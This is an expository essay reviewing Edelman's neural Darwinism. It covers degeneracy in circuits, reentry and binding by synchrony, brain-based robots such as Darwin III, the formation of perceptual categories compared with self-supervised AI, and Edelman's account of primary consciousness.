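A 2025 follow-up to the pyloric model, *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances*, generated 100 circuits with similar output and then altered them. The rhythm survived changes in the synapses better than changes in the neurons' own electrical properties. This could both support and complicate a theory in which selection works by changing synapses. Synapses can change without breaking the circuit, but many of those changes may affect the animal too little for selection to favor one over another.

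### If almost everything is degenerate

Researchers now find degeneracy in nearly every system they examine. Albantakis, Bernard and colleagues (2024), in *The Brain's Best Kept Secret Is Its Degenerate Structure*, review examples from bacteria to human cognition. This invites the objection that the property is too common to explain much. *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction*, a 2022 study of the pyloric circuit, gives a reason to expect degeneracy. A neural circuit has far more adjustable parameters than its output has dimensions, so many settings are bound to produce much the same output. Artificial neural networks can also reach the same performance with different internal solutions.

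Degeneracy isn't always useful. The 2023 review *Degeneracy in epilepsy* extends the term to malfunctions, because different faults in the brain can lead to the same overexcitable circuits. These faults were presumably not selected for their ability to cause seizures.

The definition is also loose. No two groups of neurons are exactly alike, so "structurally different" excludes almost nothing in a brain. Paclet and Duprat discuss an example from Albantakis and colleagues in which four neurons send signals to a fifth. If each signal alone can make the fifth neuron fire, the inputs count as redundant. If the synapses are weaker and unequal, so that only certain combinations of signals can make it fire, the inputs count as degenerate. The four neurons are the same in both cases, and the classification changes only because synaptic strength counts as part of the structure.

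The objection seems right about degeneracy in general. Edelman's theory requires degeneracy, but many theories that don't involve selection would too, so finding it in a brain is weak evidence for his theory.

Paclet and Duprat suggest a stricter test, in which researchers must show that several circuits do the same job and that these circuits behave differently in conditions they were not chosen for. Some results already fit this description. Bernard cites work from Marder's laboratory in which warming left the rhythm stable in some animals but not in others. *Degeneracy in neuronal bifurcation landscapes* (Cafaro, Bernard and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar approach to a model of a single neuron. It examines how well different settings that lead to the same sequence of changes in the neuron's behavior withstand changes in the potassium outside the cell.

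The claim that two circuits are degenerate can fail, since they might respond alike to every disturbance anyone tries. But finding a difference in their responses doesn't show that the brain uses it. To show that, researchers would need two circuits in the same animal that can both handle a task, and a change in the task that suits one better than the other. If Edelman is right, the better-suited circuit should strengthen with practice and take over more of the task.

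## Reentry between brain maps and the simulations that tested it

Experience can make a neuronal group in one map better at responding to an edge, and a group in another map better at responding to a touch, without either group affecting the other. Edelman proposed reentry as the mechanism that makes the maps work together.

### What counts as reentry

In 1993 Edelman defined reentry as continuous two-way signaling between separate neuronal groups over many parallel, orderly connections. His definition included signaling within a single map, between maps, and through longer loops involving the basal ganglia and the cerebellum, which lie outside the cortex and help control movement.

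Twenty years later Edelman and Gally narrowed the definition of reentry to two local populations of excitatory neurons stimulating each other at the same time. Signals must run both ways between the populations, but no individual pair of neurons needs to be connected in both directions. The definition seems to leave out the loops through the basal ganglia and the cerebellum, where inhibitory neurons do much of the signaling. It also fits awkwardly with a suggestion later in the same review that the long fibers between areas may end mainly on inhibitory neurons, in which case firing at one site would briefly quiet the other.

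Reentrant signals can travel long distances by three routes through the white matter, the bundles of fibers beneath the cortex. Fibers through the corpus callosum connect an area with the matching area in the opposite hemisphere. Other fibers run in both directions between each area and its own part of the thalamus. Association fibers connect different areas within one hemisphere. Over shorter distances, some neurons in the upper layers of the cortex send branches sideways for up to several millimeters.

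Edelman and Gally thought the association fibers did the most to combine memories and current input into a conscious scene. However, the evidence that these fibers run both ways is incomplete. MRI scans can trace a bundle of fibers but don't show which way its signals travel. In the few cases where researchers have checked with chemical tracers, most but not all of the bundles ran both ways.

Edelman insisted on distinguishing reentry from feedback, a word he used as the early control engineers did. A thermostat compares a room's temperature with the setting and sends a signal about the difference along a fixed path to the heater. The designer decides in advance what the signal means and where it goes. Reentry uses many paths at once and has no preset output to correct. Its signals acquire meaning through the animal's experience.

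This contrast is clear for thermostats but less so for brains. Engineers now build controllers with many parallel channels, and many neuroscientists call any connection from a later visual area to an earlier one "feedback", whatever it carries. In theories of predictive coding, the fibers running back carry predictions and the fibers running forward carry the errors in those predictions. Such a loop is parallel and runs both ways, as Edelman required, yet it corrects errors. Researchers who find two-way fibers between two areas therefore still have to find out what the signals do before they can establish reentry in Edelman's full sense.

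### Two maps and one cup

The smallest reentrant system, which Edelman called a classification couple, consists of two maps that receive different signals from the same object. Suppose a monkey looks at a cup while running a finger around its rim. In a visual map, the sight of the rim excites group P strongly and group Q weakly. In a touch map, the movement of the finger excites group X strongly and group Y weakly. The signals have arrived by separate channels, and neither map has received the other's input.

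P and X now send signals to each other's maps. Signals from P reach both X and Y, but they have more effect on X because it is already firing strongly. Likewise, signals from X have more effect on P than on Q. Because P and X are active together, the synapses between them strengthen in both directions, while those between P and Y change little.

After the monkey has handled the cup twenty times, seeing the rim alone raises the activity of X, and touching the rim in the dark raises the activity of P. The two groups are connected because they repeatedly responded to the same thing at the same time, although neither carries a label that means "rim".

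The exchange can also resolve competing responses. If the light is poor and P and Q respond equally, signals from X will make P fire more, which strengthens X's activity in turn. Edelman called reentry constructive because it can lead to responses that neither map would have produced alone.

The idea that connections strengthen between cells that are active together is common in neuroscience and compatible with most theories of learning. Edelman adds that the reentrant exchange selects groups in both maps at once and continues while the animal perceives, so it affects the present response as well as later ones.

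### The binding problem

To solve the binding problem, the brain has to keep track of which features belong to the same object. If a red cup is the only thing in view, it could be enough to register red and cup-shaped separately. But if a green ball rolls past the cup, the color maps register red and green, the form maps register a cup and a ball, and the motion maps register movement. A green cup sliding past a red ball would produce the same responses, so they don't distinguish the two scenes.

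Edelman distinguished binding from linking. Linking joins responses to one kind of feature, such as the short edges that make up an outline. Binding joins responses to different kinds of features, such as an outline, its color and its movement. The mechanism has to be fast, because either can happen within 50 to 500 milliseconds.

Edelman objected to one obvious solution, a master area. Evidence for such an area is lacking, and he argued that it would need instructions for combining the signals, or something like a little person in the head to look at them, and the theory would then have to explain the little person. The area would also need 8 million cells to have one for every combination of 10 colors, 100 shapes, 8 directions of movement and 1,000 positions, and it would still have none for a shape the animal had never seen.

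In *Visual binding, reentry, and neuronal synchrony in a physically situated brain-based device*, Seth, McKinstry and colleagues divide most of the other solutions into two classes. In the first, areas toward the front or top of the brain direct attention to one place at a time, and the brain combines the features it finds there. The second, which Edelman's group favored, relies on synchrony. Neurons that respond to the same object fire in step, while those that respond to another object fire at other moments. In the example, the groups for red and for the cup's shape might fire together every 25 milliseconds, and the groups for green, round and moving might fire together in the gaps. Reentry would synchronize the groups that respond to the same object.

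### Simulations of grouping

Edelman's group tested this idea with computer models. In 1989 Leif Finkel and Edelman simulated three visual areas, one each for line orientation, motion and places where one surface hides another. The model responded to illusory contours, which are edges that people see where the image has none. For example, three black disks with wedges cut out can make a white triangle seem to lie on top. The areas may respond to such an image in conflicting ways, because the disks look partly covered but most of each side of the triangle has no line. Edelman reported that reentry resolved such conflicts.

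The model gives one possible explanation of illusory contours, but reentry may not be necessary to produce them. Kalar, Garrigan and colleagues (2010) based their own contour model on an earlier feed-forward model, in which signals run only from the image to later stages.

Also in 1989, Olaf Sporns and colleagues simulated linking within a single visual area. When a long bar moved across the model's field of view, groups whose receptive fields did not overlap fired in step. When two short bars moved at the same speed, in line but with a gap between them, the distant groups no longer fired in step. This result only partly matches recordings from cats, though Edelman saw the two as agreeing. Gray and colleagues had reported that synchrony in cats weakened when two short bars moved together and vanished when they moved in opposite directions. Wilson and Bower also compared continuous and broken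 bars in a simulation. In their model, activity at two sites about 6 millimeters apart rose and fell together, mostly at 30 to 60 cycles per second, which is roughly the range recorded in cats.

In 1991, Sporns and colleagues built a model of 50,720 cells, arranged as a 16-by-16 array of neuronal groups. Its input was several bars moving together among other bars that moved at random. Groups responding to the bars that moved together soon fired in synchrony. The connections from each group spread over a much smaller distance than the whole pattern, so the synchrony must have passed from neighbor to neighbor.

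In a harder test, two identical patterns of vertical bars overlapped and moved in different directions. The sample that Edelman reproduced covers 20 milliseconds, starting about 150 milliseconds after the patterns appeared. For the first 10 milliseconds, mainly the groups responding to the pattern moving right were active. Then they fell silent and the groups responding to the other pattern became active. The timing of activity therefore distinguished the two patterns, even though their position and texture did not.

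When Sporns and colleagues disrupted the reentrant connections, the synchrony that grouping depended on disappeared. Grouping also required rapid changes in synaptic strength, so reentrant connections alone were not enough. The model's groupings followed several of the Gestalt laws, which describe how people group things that are close together, look alike or move together. This is a success because a model could have produced synchrony but grouped the wrong things.

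### From one area to several

Linking bars within one area does not solve the binding problem, which concerns different features in different areas. Tononi, Sporns and Edelman (1992), in *Reentry and the problem of integrating multiple cortical areas*, simulated nine areas in three streams, for form, color and motion. The model also had motor and reward systems, and it learned to turn its simulated eye toward a preferred object. It could tell apart two or more objects in the same scene wherever they appeared, with no area in charge of the others. According to Seth and colleagues, its performance showed that reentrant connections within and between areas helped it recognize objects. They also noted that the objects came from a small set and were always the same size, and that the model was never tested in a noisy, changing environment.

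Seth and colleagues built the robot Darwin VIII to remove these limits. Its simulated nervous system had 28 areas, 53,450 units and about 1.7 million connections. The robot moved around a black-walled enclosure with pairs of colored shapes on two opposite walls. When the target was a red diamond, the other shapes were a red square and a green diamond, so neither color nor shape alone could identify the target.

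Seth, McKinstry and colleagues (2009) describe the experiment in the patent *Mobile brain-based device for use in a real world environment*. It had two stages. During training, a tone sounded from the target's side whenever the robot came near a pair of shapes. The robot had a built-in tendency to turn toward the tone, and over about 24 approaches it could learn to associate the tone with the target. The researchers then switched off the speakers and measured how much of each approach the robot spent with the target in the center of its view. They used three versions of the nervous system, which differed in the details of their wiring, and trained each on four targets.

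All the versions tracked their targets more than 80 percent of the time, although the shapes changed in size and position as the robot moved. The researchers then cut many of the reentrant connections between areas, leaving a mostly feed-forward system, and increased the output of some units to compensate for the lost activity. Tracking became significantly worse whether they made the cuts only for testing or for both training and testing. The median correlation between the timing of different areas fell from 0.36 to 0.21 with cuts during testing alone, and to 0.17 with cuts during both stages.

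This is probably the best of the simulations, because the robot had to act on the result of binding. But it doesn't separate the effects of reentry and synchrony. Each simulated unit had one number for its activity and another for its phase, meaning the moment in a repeating cycle when it fired. The researchers made units tend to adopt the phase of their strongest inputs, and strengthened synapses between units with similar phases. Cutting reentry therefore removed both the signals from later areas and the main way that areas synchronized.

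The comparison also favored reentry because Seth and colleagues designed the nervous system around reentrant connections and then removed them. This could show that their network needed reentry, but not that every network does. A network designed to run in one direction might have learned to recognize a red diamond well, for example with units that respond only to certain combinations of color and shape.

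The largest model from Edelman's institute, described in *Large-scale model of mammalian thalamocortical systems* (Izhikevich and Edelman, 2008), simulated one million neurons of 22 types, with almost half a billion synapses, but did not test binding. Its long-range wiring came from scans of a human brain and its local circuits from the visual cortex of cats. A cluster of 60 processors needed a minute to simulate each second of activity. After half an hour of simulated time with small random inputs, the network could stay active without any input.

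Several of the simulated network's properties resembled those of real brains. Its regions developed different rhythms, although Izhikevich and Edelman had given them all essentially the same local circuit, so the long-range connections must have caused most of the differences. But the researchers showed the network no objects and left simulating lesions for later work. The simulation therefore provides no evidence about what happens to perception without reentry.

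Two results are a little awkward for binding by synchrony. The model produced fast rhythms of 40 to 50 cycles per second, but they were out of step at different places and mostly canceled out over about a centimeter. This may not mean much, since the network had nothing to bind. Adding a single spike, the electrical pulse of one neuron, also changed the firing pattern of the entire simulated cortex within half a second. Izhikevich and Edelman thought this could mean either that every spike matters or that individual spikes are so unreliable that only statistical patterns do. In the second case, a brain that marks objects by the exact timing of spikes would need some way to protect that timing.

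Together the simulations show that reentry can be enough to group features in an artificial nervous system without a master area. This counters the complaint that Edelman's proposal was too vague to work. The simulations don't show that real brains bind features this way, and a robot's success at finding a red diamond isn't evidence that it experiences the diamond.

### Does synchrony bind anything?

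In *Synchrony unbound* (1999), Michael Shadlen and Anthony Movshon criticized binding by synchrony. They argued that synchrony could at most mark features as belonging together, and that something else would have to do the hard part of working out which features to mark. Edelman's simulations offer an answer for simple scenes, because their wiring synchronized neuronal groups when bars moved together. It is less clear how this would work for a cup half hidden behind a book, where knowing what cups look like probably helps.

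Shadlen and Movshon also doubted that neurons could detect the signal, because a cortical neuron receives input from thousands of others, and many spikes will arrive within the same few milliseconds by chance. They also thought that researchers might be looking in the wrong part of the brain. Much of the evidence for synchrony came from the early visual cortex, but some people with damage to the parietal lobes, toward the top and back of the brain, see colors and shapes and combine them wrongly, which suggests that binding depends on areas well beyond the early visual cortex.

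Charles Gray and Wolf Singer, who had made the cat recordings, defended the hypothesis in the same issue of *Neuron*, arguing in part that synchrony depends on how the parts of a scene relate to one another. A year later, Azouz and Gray partly answered the question of how neurons could detect synchrony. They found that neurons in the visual cortex of cats fire at a lower voltage when the voltage has risen quickly, as it does when many inputs arrive together. This makes a neuron more sensitive to synchronized input, but the finding doesn't show that the brain uses that sensitivity to bind features.

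The direct tests went mostly against binding by synchrony. In 2003 Thiele and Stoner recorded from neurons in a motion area of monkeys viewing two overlapping sets of stripes. Depending on details of the image, people see such stripes either as one moving pattern or as two surfaces sliding over each other. Synchrony between neurons did not increase when the stripes should have looked like one pattern. The following year, Roelfsema and colleagues trained monkeys to decide which parts of an image belonged to the same curve. Synchrony in the primary visual cortex was unrelated to the grouping, but the firing rates of two neurons varied together most strongly when both responded to parts of the same curve.

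Edelman cited an experiment in which cutting the corpus callosum abolished synchrony between the two hemispheres. This is good evidence that reentrant fibers produce the synchrony, but not that the animal needs it. Edelman and Gally point out that people and animals without a callosum seem nearly normal. But careful testing shows that people whose callosum has been surgically cut often can't compare an object on the left of their field of view with one on the right, so the callosum clearly helps combine information from the two hemispheres. The experiment doesn't show whether this depends on synchrony or on the ordinary exchange of signals.

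The neuroscientist Semir Zeki doubts that the visual areas work in synchrony. His experiments suggest that people become aware of a change in color slightly before a change in direction of motion, even when both happen at once. *Towards neuro-inspired symbolic models of cognition* (Bonzon, 2017) quotes his view that the visual brain has no central clock and is "a massively asynchronous organ". On this view, binding may happen elsewhere, and only after the separate areas have finished processing. But a lag of less than a tenth of a second in awareness would still leave time for reentry to connect the areas afterwards.

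### Cause or by-product

Synchrony could also result from communication between areas without contributing to it. Suppose one area has a strong rhythm and sends signals to another. An electrode in the receiving area will pick up the arriving signals, so the two recordings will rise and fall together even if the receiving neurons do not follow the rhythm. Schneider, Broggini and colleagues argued in 2021 that this can explain much of the synchrony measured between areas.

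Spyropoulos, Schneider and colleagues (2024), in *Distinct feedforward and feedback pathways for cell-type specific attention effects*, looked for such a case in monkeys by recording simultaneously from the primary visual cortex and V4, a later visual area. When a monkey paid attention to a stimulus, the fast rhythms in the two areas' field potentials became more synchronized, as supporters of synchrony would expect. But the rhythm from the primary visual cortex affected only certain inhibitory neurons in the V4 layer where the signals arrive, and not V4's excitatory neurons. Attention still raised the firing rates of those excitatory neurons, and the increase in V4's upper layers came before the one in the primary visual cortex.

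In this case, the rhythm does not seem to have carried the effect of attention from one area to the next. The order of events also suggests that signals travelled back from the later area to the earlier one, which is compatible with reentry. However, the study tested attention, not the binding of features, so it weakens the case for one proposed role of synchrony but does not rule out others.

Recordings from people have given synchrony some new support. In *Binding of cortical functional modules by synchronous high-frequency oscillations*, Garrett, Verzhbinsky and colleagues (2024) used electrodes inside patients' skulls to look for ripples, bursts of about 90 cycles per second that last around a tenth of a second, while the patients read words and judged their meaning. Ripples occurred together in areas for the form of words, for meaning and for choosing a response, at about the times when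 the patients would have had to combine this information. The ripples stayed synchronized even between places more than 12 centimeters apart. More ripples occurred together before correct responses.

The link with correct responses makes it less likely that these ripples are noise. But good communication between areas could cause both the ripples and the correct responses. Nobody changed the timing of the ripples while keeping the amount of firing the same, so the study can't establish whether the ripples help produce correct responses or only accompany them. The evidence from vision currently favors the by-product view, at least for the fast rhythms that Edelman's group relied on, but the role of these brief ripples is still open.

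Edelman's theory could survive without binding by synchrony. In *The role of competitive inhibition and top-down feedback in binding*, Wyatte, Herd and colleagues (2012) propose that neurons compete by inhibiting one another and that signals from later areas help determine which neurons win. Such signals would count as reentry under Edelman's definition if the earlier areas were stimulating the later ones at the same time. Edelman and Gally also thought that reentrant networks could suppress rival patterns of activity, and the learning rule in Izhikevich and Edelman's model favors firing at fixed intervals, not necessarily simultaneous firing. But replacing synchrony with competition would weaken the earlier simulations' support for the theory, because most of them grouped features by synchronous firing.

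## How categories could form without labels

Reentry could link the color, shape and feel of one cup, but an animal also has to treat different cups alike and tell them apart from other things. Edelman called this ability perceptual categorization. It is hard to explain because the objects have no labels, and the animal usually has neither a teacher nor a program that contains the answer.

Animals without language can categorize well. Edelman cited experiments in which pigeons that had seen a few photographs from one class, such as fish, responded correctly to many new pictures from that class. Experimenters usually reward pigeons for pecking at the right pictures, which gives the birds some help, but the reward doesn't identify what the fish have in common.

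### From movement to category

Edelman's explanation relied on what he called a global mapping, a changing loop of sensory and motor maps linked by reentry. Suppose a young monkey picks up a fig and turns it over. The movement changes the signals to several maps at once. The image of the fig rotates, the pressure on the fingertips shifts, and sensors in the muscles and joints register the hand's new position (kinesthesia). Meanwhile, reentry links the neuronal groups in different maps that respond to these changes.

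Some combinations of active groups lead the monkey to squeeze and bite the fig. If it tastes sweet, the monkey's value system strengthens the synapses that were active just beforehand. The next soft, dark, round object will then be more likely to activate a similar combination of groups and lead to another squeeze and bite. These movements produce new sensations, and the loop continues.

In this account, figs form a category because they tend to produce similar neural activity and behavior in the monkey, which needs no stored definition of a fig. The category can change, for instance if the monkey bites into a few unripe figs.

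Edelman wrote that "perception depends upon action," and he rejected the idea that a sensory area first identifies an object and then runs a program to produce a movement. Krichmar and Hwu (2022), in *Design Principles for Neurorobotics*, give an example. A toy block on a table of similar color is hard for a computer to pick out in a still image. Fitzpatrick and Metta built a robot that moved its hand until it happened to hit the block. Its motion detectors responded when the block moved, which let it distinguish the block from the table. Krichmar and Hwu add that brains keep a copy of each motor command and use it to predict what the movement will feel like, so an unexpected bump suggests that the hand has hit a separate object.

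The robot shows that movement can provide information that a still image lacks. But people can recognize a photograph that appears too briefly for their eyes to move, so perception doesn't always need a new movement. Edelman could reply that earlier movements shaped the maps people use to recognize the photograph. That is plausible, but weaker than his view that continual movement is part of perception.

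### Darwin III

A global mapping involves so much of the brain that nobody can follow all its neurons in a living animal. Edelman, George Reeke and their colleagues therefore used a supercomputer to simulate an entire creature, Darwin III, with a nervous system, a body and surroundings. The creature stayed in one place and had a movable eye and an arm with four joints. It could sense visual contrast, light touch at the end of the arm, and the positions of its joints.

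Objects of different shapes moved across Darwin III's field of view. One random number generator chose and moved the objects, and a separate one drove Darwin III's initial neural activity. At first the arm moved in many directions, even from the same starting position. Whenever the eye or arm did something useful, built-in value networks strengthened recently active synapses. With experience, the eye came to follow any object and the arm reached toward its target.

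The arm's four joints allowed it to reach the same point in many ways. Darwin III produced a variety of gestures, and selection favored those that brought the arm closer to the object. An engineer might instead have written a program to calculate the angle of each joint. Reaching is probably the clearest case of selection in the simulation, because the variants came first and their results determined which ones became stronger.

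Edelman and Reeke, in *Categorization automata employing neuronal group selection with reentry*, a patent, describe an automaton whose design closely matches Darwin III's. It had 5,747 simulated neurons and 153,252 connections. It categorized an object in several steps:

1. When the arm touched an object, every joint except the shoulder locked, and the end of the arm began to trace the object's edge. The movements started in random directions, but touch signals kept them close to the edge.
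2. Cells in the visual system responded to short lines at four different tilts. Other cells combined these responses over large parts of the image, losing detail but keeping information about which features occurred together.
3. Some kinesthetic cells responded when the arm kept moving in one direction, as it would along a smooth edge. Others responded when it kept changing direction, as it would along a bumpy one.
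4. When tracing had produced nothing new for a while, a separate network reactivated the visual and kinesthetic cells that had recently been active. These two populations also exchanged reentrant signals.
5. If the right visual and kinesthetic groups were active together, the automaton responded to the object. A striped, bumpy object triggered a reflex in which the arm swatted it away.

The researchers tested Darwin III on 55 objects, with eight trials for each, and counted how often its arm flailed. Darwin III divided the objects into two classes. Objects that were both striped and bumpy set off the flailing, and those that were smooth or had no stripes did not.

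### What the designers supplied

Edelman's team programmed Darwin III's anatomy, including its sensors, the general layout of its connections and its value networks. They did not program its behavior, such as how the eye followed an object or what path the arm took. No two versions of Darwin III behaved identically, though their behavior tended to develop in the same direction. When the researchers removed the value networks, Darwin III's behavior no longer settled into any consistent pattern.

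However, the anatomy in the patent largely determines the two classes. It already includes cells for lines and for smooth and bumpy edges, as well as the swatting reflex. Because the designers chose these features, the automaton doesn't have to learn that lines or bumps matter. Edelman and Reeke write that designers can choose the visual detectors to suit features "likely to be relevant for identifying and sorting" the objects, and that a user could train the automaton to reject a different class.

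Real animals also inherit feature detectors and reflexes, and Edelman thought evolution had supplied part of the solution. But in the simulation, the designers supplied that part, and they knew which objects the creature would meet.

Edelman thought the separate random number generators helped to avoid building in the answer, but he acknowledged that the team had designed the nervous system and the stimuli at the same time and could have unintentionally biased the result. The simulated world was also so simple that Darwin III's behavior was hard to compare with that of real animals.

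### Blocks on a real floor

The team's next device, NOMAD, was a wheeled machine one meter high that moved around a real room. It had a camera and a magnetic snout for picking up blocks. A supercomputer simulated its nervous system, called Darwin IV, and communicated with NOMAD by radio. The researchers trained NOMAD to follow a moving light and to collect colored blocks and bring them to a home position. The snout sent signals to the value system about the blocks it touched. After a series of contacts, NOMAD sorted the blocks by how much light they reflected, wherever the researchers had placed them, but it could not do this when they cut the value circuits.

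*Learning in and from Brain-Based Devices* (Edelman, 2007) describes a later device, Darwin VII, which had about 20,000 simulated units and 450,000 connections. It explored a room with metal blocks painted with stripes or blobs. A gripper measured how well each block conducted electricity, which served as its taste. Striped blocks conducted well and tasted good, while blocks with blobs conducted poorly and tasted bad. At first Darwin VII responded only to taste. After about ten encounters, it responded to the blocks' appearance alone, and more than 90 percent of the time it gripped the striped blocks and backed away from the others.

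These devices avoided the need to simulate a realistic world, since real blocks appear at different distances and angles without anyone programming this. They did less to remove the designers' possible bias, because the researchers still chose the patterns and matched each one to a taste. Taste therefore worked much like a label with two values, good and bad, though Edelman could fairly answer that food does the same for animals. Darwin VII also developed activity in a higher visual area that depended on its particular history with striped blocks, so it had learned something about appearance as well as which blocks to grip.

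### Machines that learn without human labels

Researchers have since developed much more powerful ways for machines to learn without human labels. In unsupervised learning, a program looks for structure in unlabeled data, for example by clustering similar items. The designer still has to decide what counts as similar, and often how many clusters to use.

*Unsupervised learning architecture based on neural Darwinism and Hopfield networks recognizes symbols* (Stepanik, 2023) applied Edelman's idea to the letters of the alphabet. The program had 49,961 groups of 16 simple neurons, and the connections within each group began with random strengths. Each letter was a pattern of black and white squares on a four-by-four grid. Every group started from this pattern and changed step by step until it became stable. A group that needed few changes counted as recognizing the letter, and it passed some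 of its connection strengths to neighboring groups.

Before training, about 15 percent of the letters matched no group's stable pattern, and half matched the stable patterns of at most three groups. After training, most groups had a letter as a stable pattern. A second layer of 250 groups, which received signals only from the first layer, learned nearly all the letters.

This experiment shows that selection among random groups can work without movement, labels or a value system. But the program learned only one fixed form of each of the 26 letters, so the experiment doesn't test whether it could treat different handwritten versions of an H as the same letter. Recognizing varied examples as the same thing is the harder part of categorization, and pigeons do it well.

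Most large AI models now rely on self-supervised learning, in which the correct answers come from the data itself. A language model learns to predict the next piece of text, and the actual text is the correct answer. Some image models learn to predict hidden parts of a picture. Others learn to produce similar internal descriptions of two altered copies of the same picture. Gradient descent trains all of these models.

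Categories can emerge as a by-product of training. An image model trained without labels may represent most dogs in similar ways. With a simple classifier added afterwards, the best such models can distinguish a thousand kinds of object quite accurately. This is much stronger evidence than Darwin III's two classes that categories can form without labels, and it also shows that a machine can form them without moving.

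Designers still influence self-supervised learning. They choose what the model must predict, just as Edelman's team chose the values built into Darwin III. People also influence the data. Photographers choose subjects that interest them and usually center them in the picture, and written text is full of human categories. A newborn animal has to find the interesting objects itself, which may be where Edelman's emphasis on action matters most.

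Some recent systems do include action. Meta's V-JEPA 2, released in 2025, first learned from more than a million hours of internet video by predicting its own internal representations of missing parts of the scene. Meta then trained a version of it on less than 62 hours of robot-arm video and records of the arms' movements. This version learned to predict how a movement would change the scene, and robots used its predictions to pick up and place objects in laboratories that were not in the training data.

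V-JEPA 2 is closer to a global mapping than a model trained only on photographs is, because it connects movements with their effects on vision. But people controlled the robot arms in the training videos, so the model did not learn from its own exploration. Most of its visual learning also took place before it received any data about the robot's actions. This suggests that action may be more important for using categories than for forming them, at least when a machine is trained on an enormous amount of video.

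### How much two classes can show

Darwin III shows that Edelman's proposal can work in at least one simple case. The system had separate maps for vision and movement. It learned to reach for objects, explored them and sorted them consistently, without a central program directing its behavior.

The two classes are weaker evidence than they may seem, because only one is defined by features its objects share. The other contained smooth striped objects, bumpy plain ones and smooth plain ones, which had little in common except that they didn't make the arm flail. The automaton in the patent, or a much simpler program, could produce the same division by detecting stripes and bumps and responding only when both were present.

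The evidence that categorization needs action is also limited. Edelman and Reeke describe an alternative version of their automaton that gets its second set of signals from another visual system instead of the tracing arm. The eye could still move, but the design did not depend on feeling the object.

Everyday categories are also less clear-cut. Cups vary in shape and material, and some are hard to tell from bowls. The same cup can be something to drink from, something fragile or a present for a friend, depending on what a person is doing. A single reflex can't show whether Edelman's mechanism would produce overlapping categories like these. To show that, a device would have to form several categories from objects its designers had not chosen, use them for different purposes, and apply them to new examples. To support the claim that action is essential, it would also have to do worse when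 it received the same sensory signals without controlling its own movements.

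## What Edelman's theory requires for primary consciousness

Edelman regarded perceptual categorization as a nonconscious process that even a machine can carry out, as Darwin III did when it sorted objects into two classes. He thought primary consciousness also requires a memory of how things have mattered to the animal, and reentrant connections between that memory and current perception.

### How the remembered present arises

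Fehlinger's *A Spring-Powered Theory of Consciousness (3 of 6)* (2000) collects passages from Edelman's books that describe the mechanism. The mechanism starts with current perceptual categorization, in which global mappings sort signals from the eyes, ears, skin and muscles. Edelman called these signals from "nonself".

Older circuits in the brainstem and the limbic system, a group of structures involved in emotion and memory, register the state of the body, such as its hormone levels. Edelman called these signals "self". The brain compares them with what the animal is perceiving, and areas of the frontal, temporal and parietal cortex categorize the results. Over time this produces value-category memory, a memory of which kinds of things have been good or bad for the animal. This memory consists of changes in synapses that make the brain likely to respond to similar things in a similar way,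 rather than stored copies of past events.

Finally, a reentrant loop connects value-category memory with the areas that handle current perception. This loop lets the animal's past affect a new perception before that perception changes the memory. Edelman thought this happened in all the senses at once and combined their results into one scene.

Suppose a monkey sees a ripe fig just as a twig snaps behind it. The fig and the noise are unrelated, but the monkey has eaten figs before and once heard a twig snap just before a leopard appeared. These memories make both perceptions important to the monkey, and it experiences a single scene with food in front and possible danger behind. Edelman called this kind of experience the remembered present because the animal is aware only of what is happening now, but its past affects what stands out.

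A blog post, *The Interaction Of Perceptual Categorisation and Value-Category Memory Through Systemic Functional Linguistics* (2019), quotes a passage from Edelman's *Bright Air, Brilliant Fire* (1992) about an animal without this loop. It could categorize what it saw and heard, and even develop a value-category memory, but could not link its perceptions into an ongoing scene. Edelman called the loop "a sufficient means" for primary consciousness to appear. He must have meant in an animal that already had the other parts, because he described those parts as necessary, so connecting any two maps in both directions would not be enough.

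In 2000 Edelman and Tononi described the active reentrant process as a "dynamic core", a changing cluster of neuronal groups that is tightly integrated but can take on a great many states.

### C and C′

In his 2003 article *Naturalizing consciousness*, Edelman used C′ for the reentrant activity of the core and C for the experience that this activity entails. University at Buffalo's *Edelman (2003) quotes* (2009) includes his statement that C′ causes our actions and further C′ events. C causes nothing, so when the twig snaps, the monkey's neural activity makes it jump, and its fear only accompanies that activity. Edelman reasoned that only physical events can move neurons and muscles, so an experience acting on them separately would be a force unknown to physics.

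This looks like epiphenomenalism, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epiphenomenalism* (1999) defines as the view that brain events cause mental events but mental events have no physical effects. Thomas Huxley, who held this view, compared mental events to a locomotive's steam whistle, which contributes nothing to the engine's work. In *Wider than the sky*, a review of Edelman's book of the same name, Zeman (2004) suspected Edelman of both epiphenomenalism and property dualism, the view that the brain's conscious properties differ in kind from its physical ones.

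Edelman replied that "C states are informational even if not causal." Experiences reflect the discriminations that C′ makes, and people have to talk about those discriminations in terms of C. Someone can say that a cup looks red but not which neurons are firing. Cooper's *Wider than the Sky*, another review of the book, quotes Edelman's remark that belief in the causal power of experience is "safe, even if scientifically false". The belief is safe because evolution has made C a reliable companion of C′.

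This explains why it is useful to talk about experience, but an epiphenomenalist could accept all of it. It also raises a problem about evidence, because Edelman's study of consciousness starts from people's reports. If C′ alone produces speech, a person would call the cup red whether or not the color felt like anything. Edelman could answer that C′ never occurs without C, but that answer depends heavily on what "entails" means.

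Cooper points out that "entails" can be read strictly or loosely. Read strictly, "C′ entails C" means that having C′ without C would be a contradiction. But the idea of a philosophical zombie, a being with all of C′ and no experience, doesn't seem contradictory. Read loosely, it means that the laws of nature guarantee that C accompanies C′. This reading is more plausible, but it needs a law connecting the two, and Edelman doesn't supply one.

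An easier way to avoid epiphenomenalism may be to identify experiences with discriminations. Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as the redness of the cup, and Closer To Truth's *Edelman’s Neural Darwinism and Reentrant Neural Circuitry* quotes Edelman as saying that "qualia are those discriminations". If having an experience is making certain discriminations, then the experience causes whatever the discriminations cause, just as heat can cook an egg even though it is only the motion of molecules. But Edelman would then have to stop saying that C is not causal. Cooper notes that he preferred to call C a property of C′ rather than the same thing as C′. In 2011 Edelman, Gally and the psychologist Bernard Baars repeated that "consciousness itself is not causal", a line that the blog Conscious Entities discusses. The charge of epiphenomenalism therefore fits what Edelman wrote,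 although a fairly small revision would avoid it.

### What each component does

The theory is named after selection, but the mechanism of the remembered present can be described with hardly any mention of it. This raises the question of what each component contributes to experience. Components can contribute in different ways, as they do in a candle flame. The burning vapor is part of the flame, and oxygen has to keep reaching it. The match that lit the flame is part of its history, and a lighter would have worked just as well.

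Developmental selection resembles the match. Once it has produced the primary repertoire, Edelman's account gives it no further task in the conscious process.

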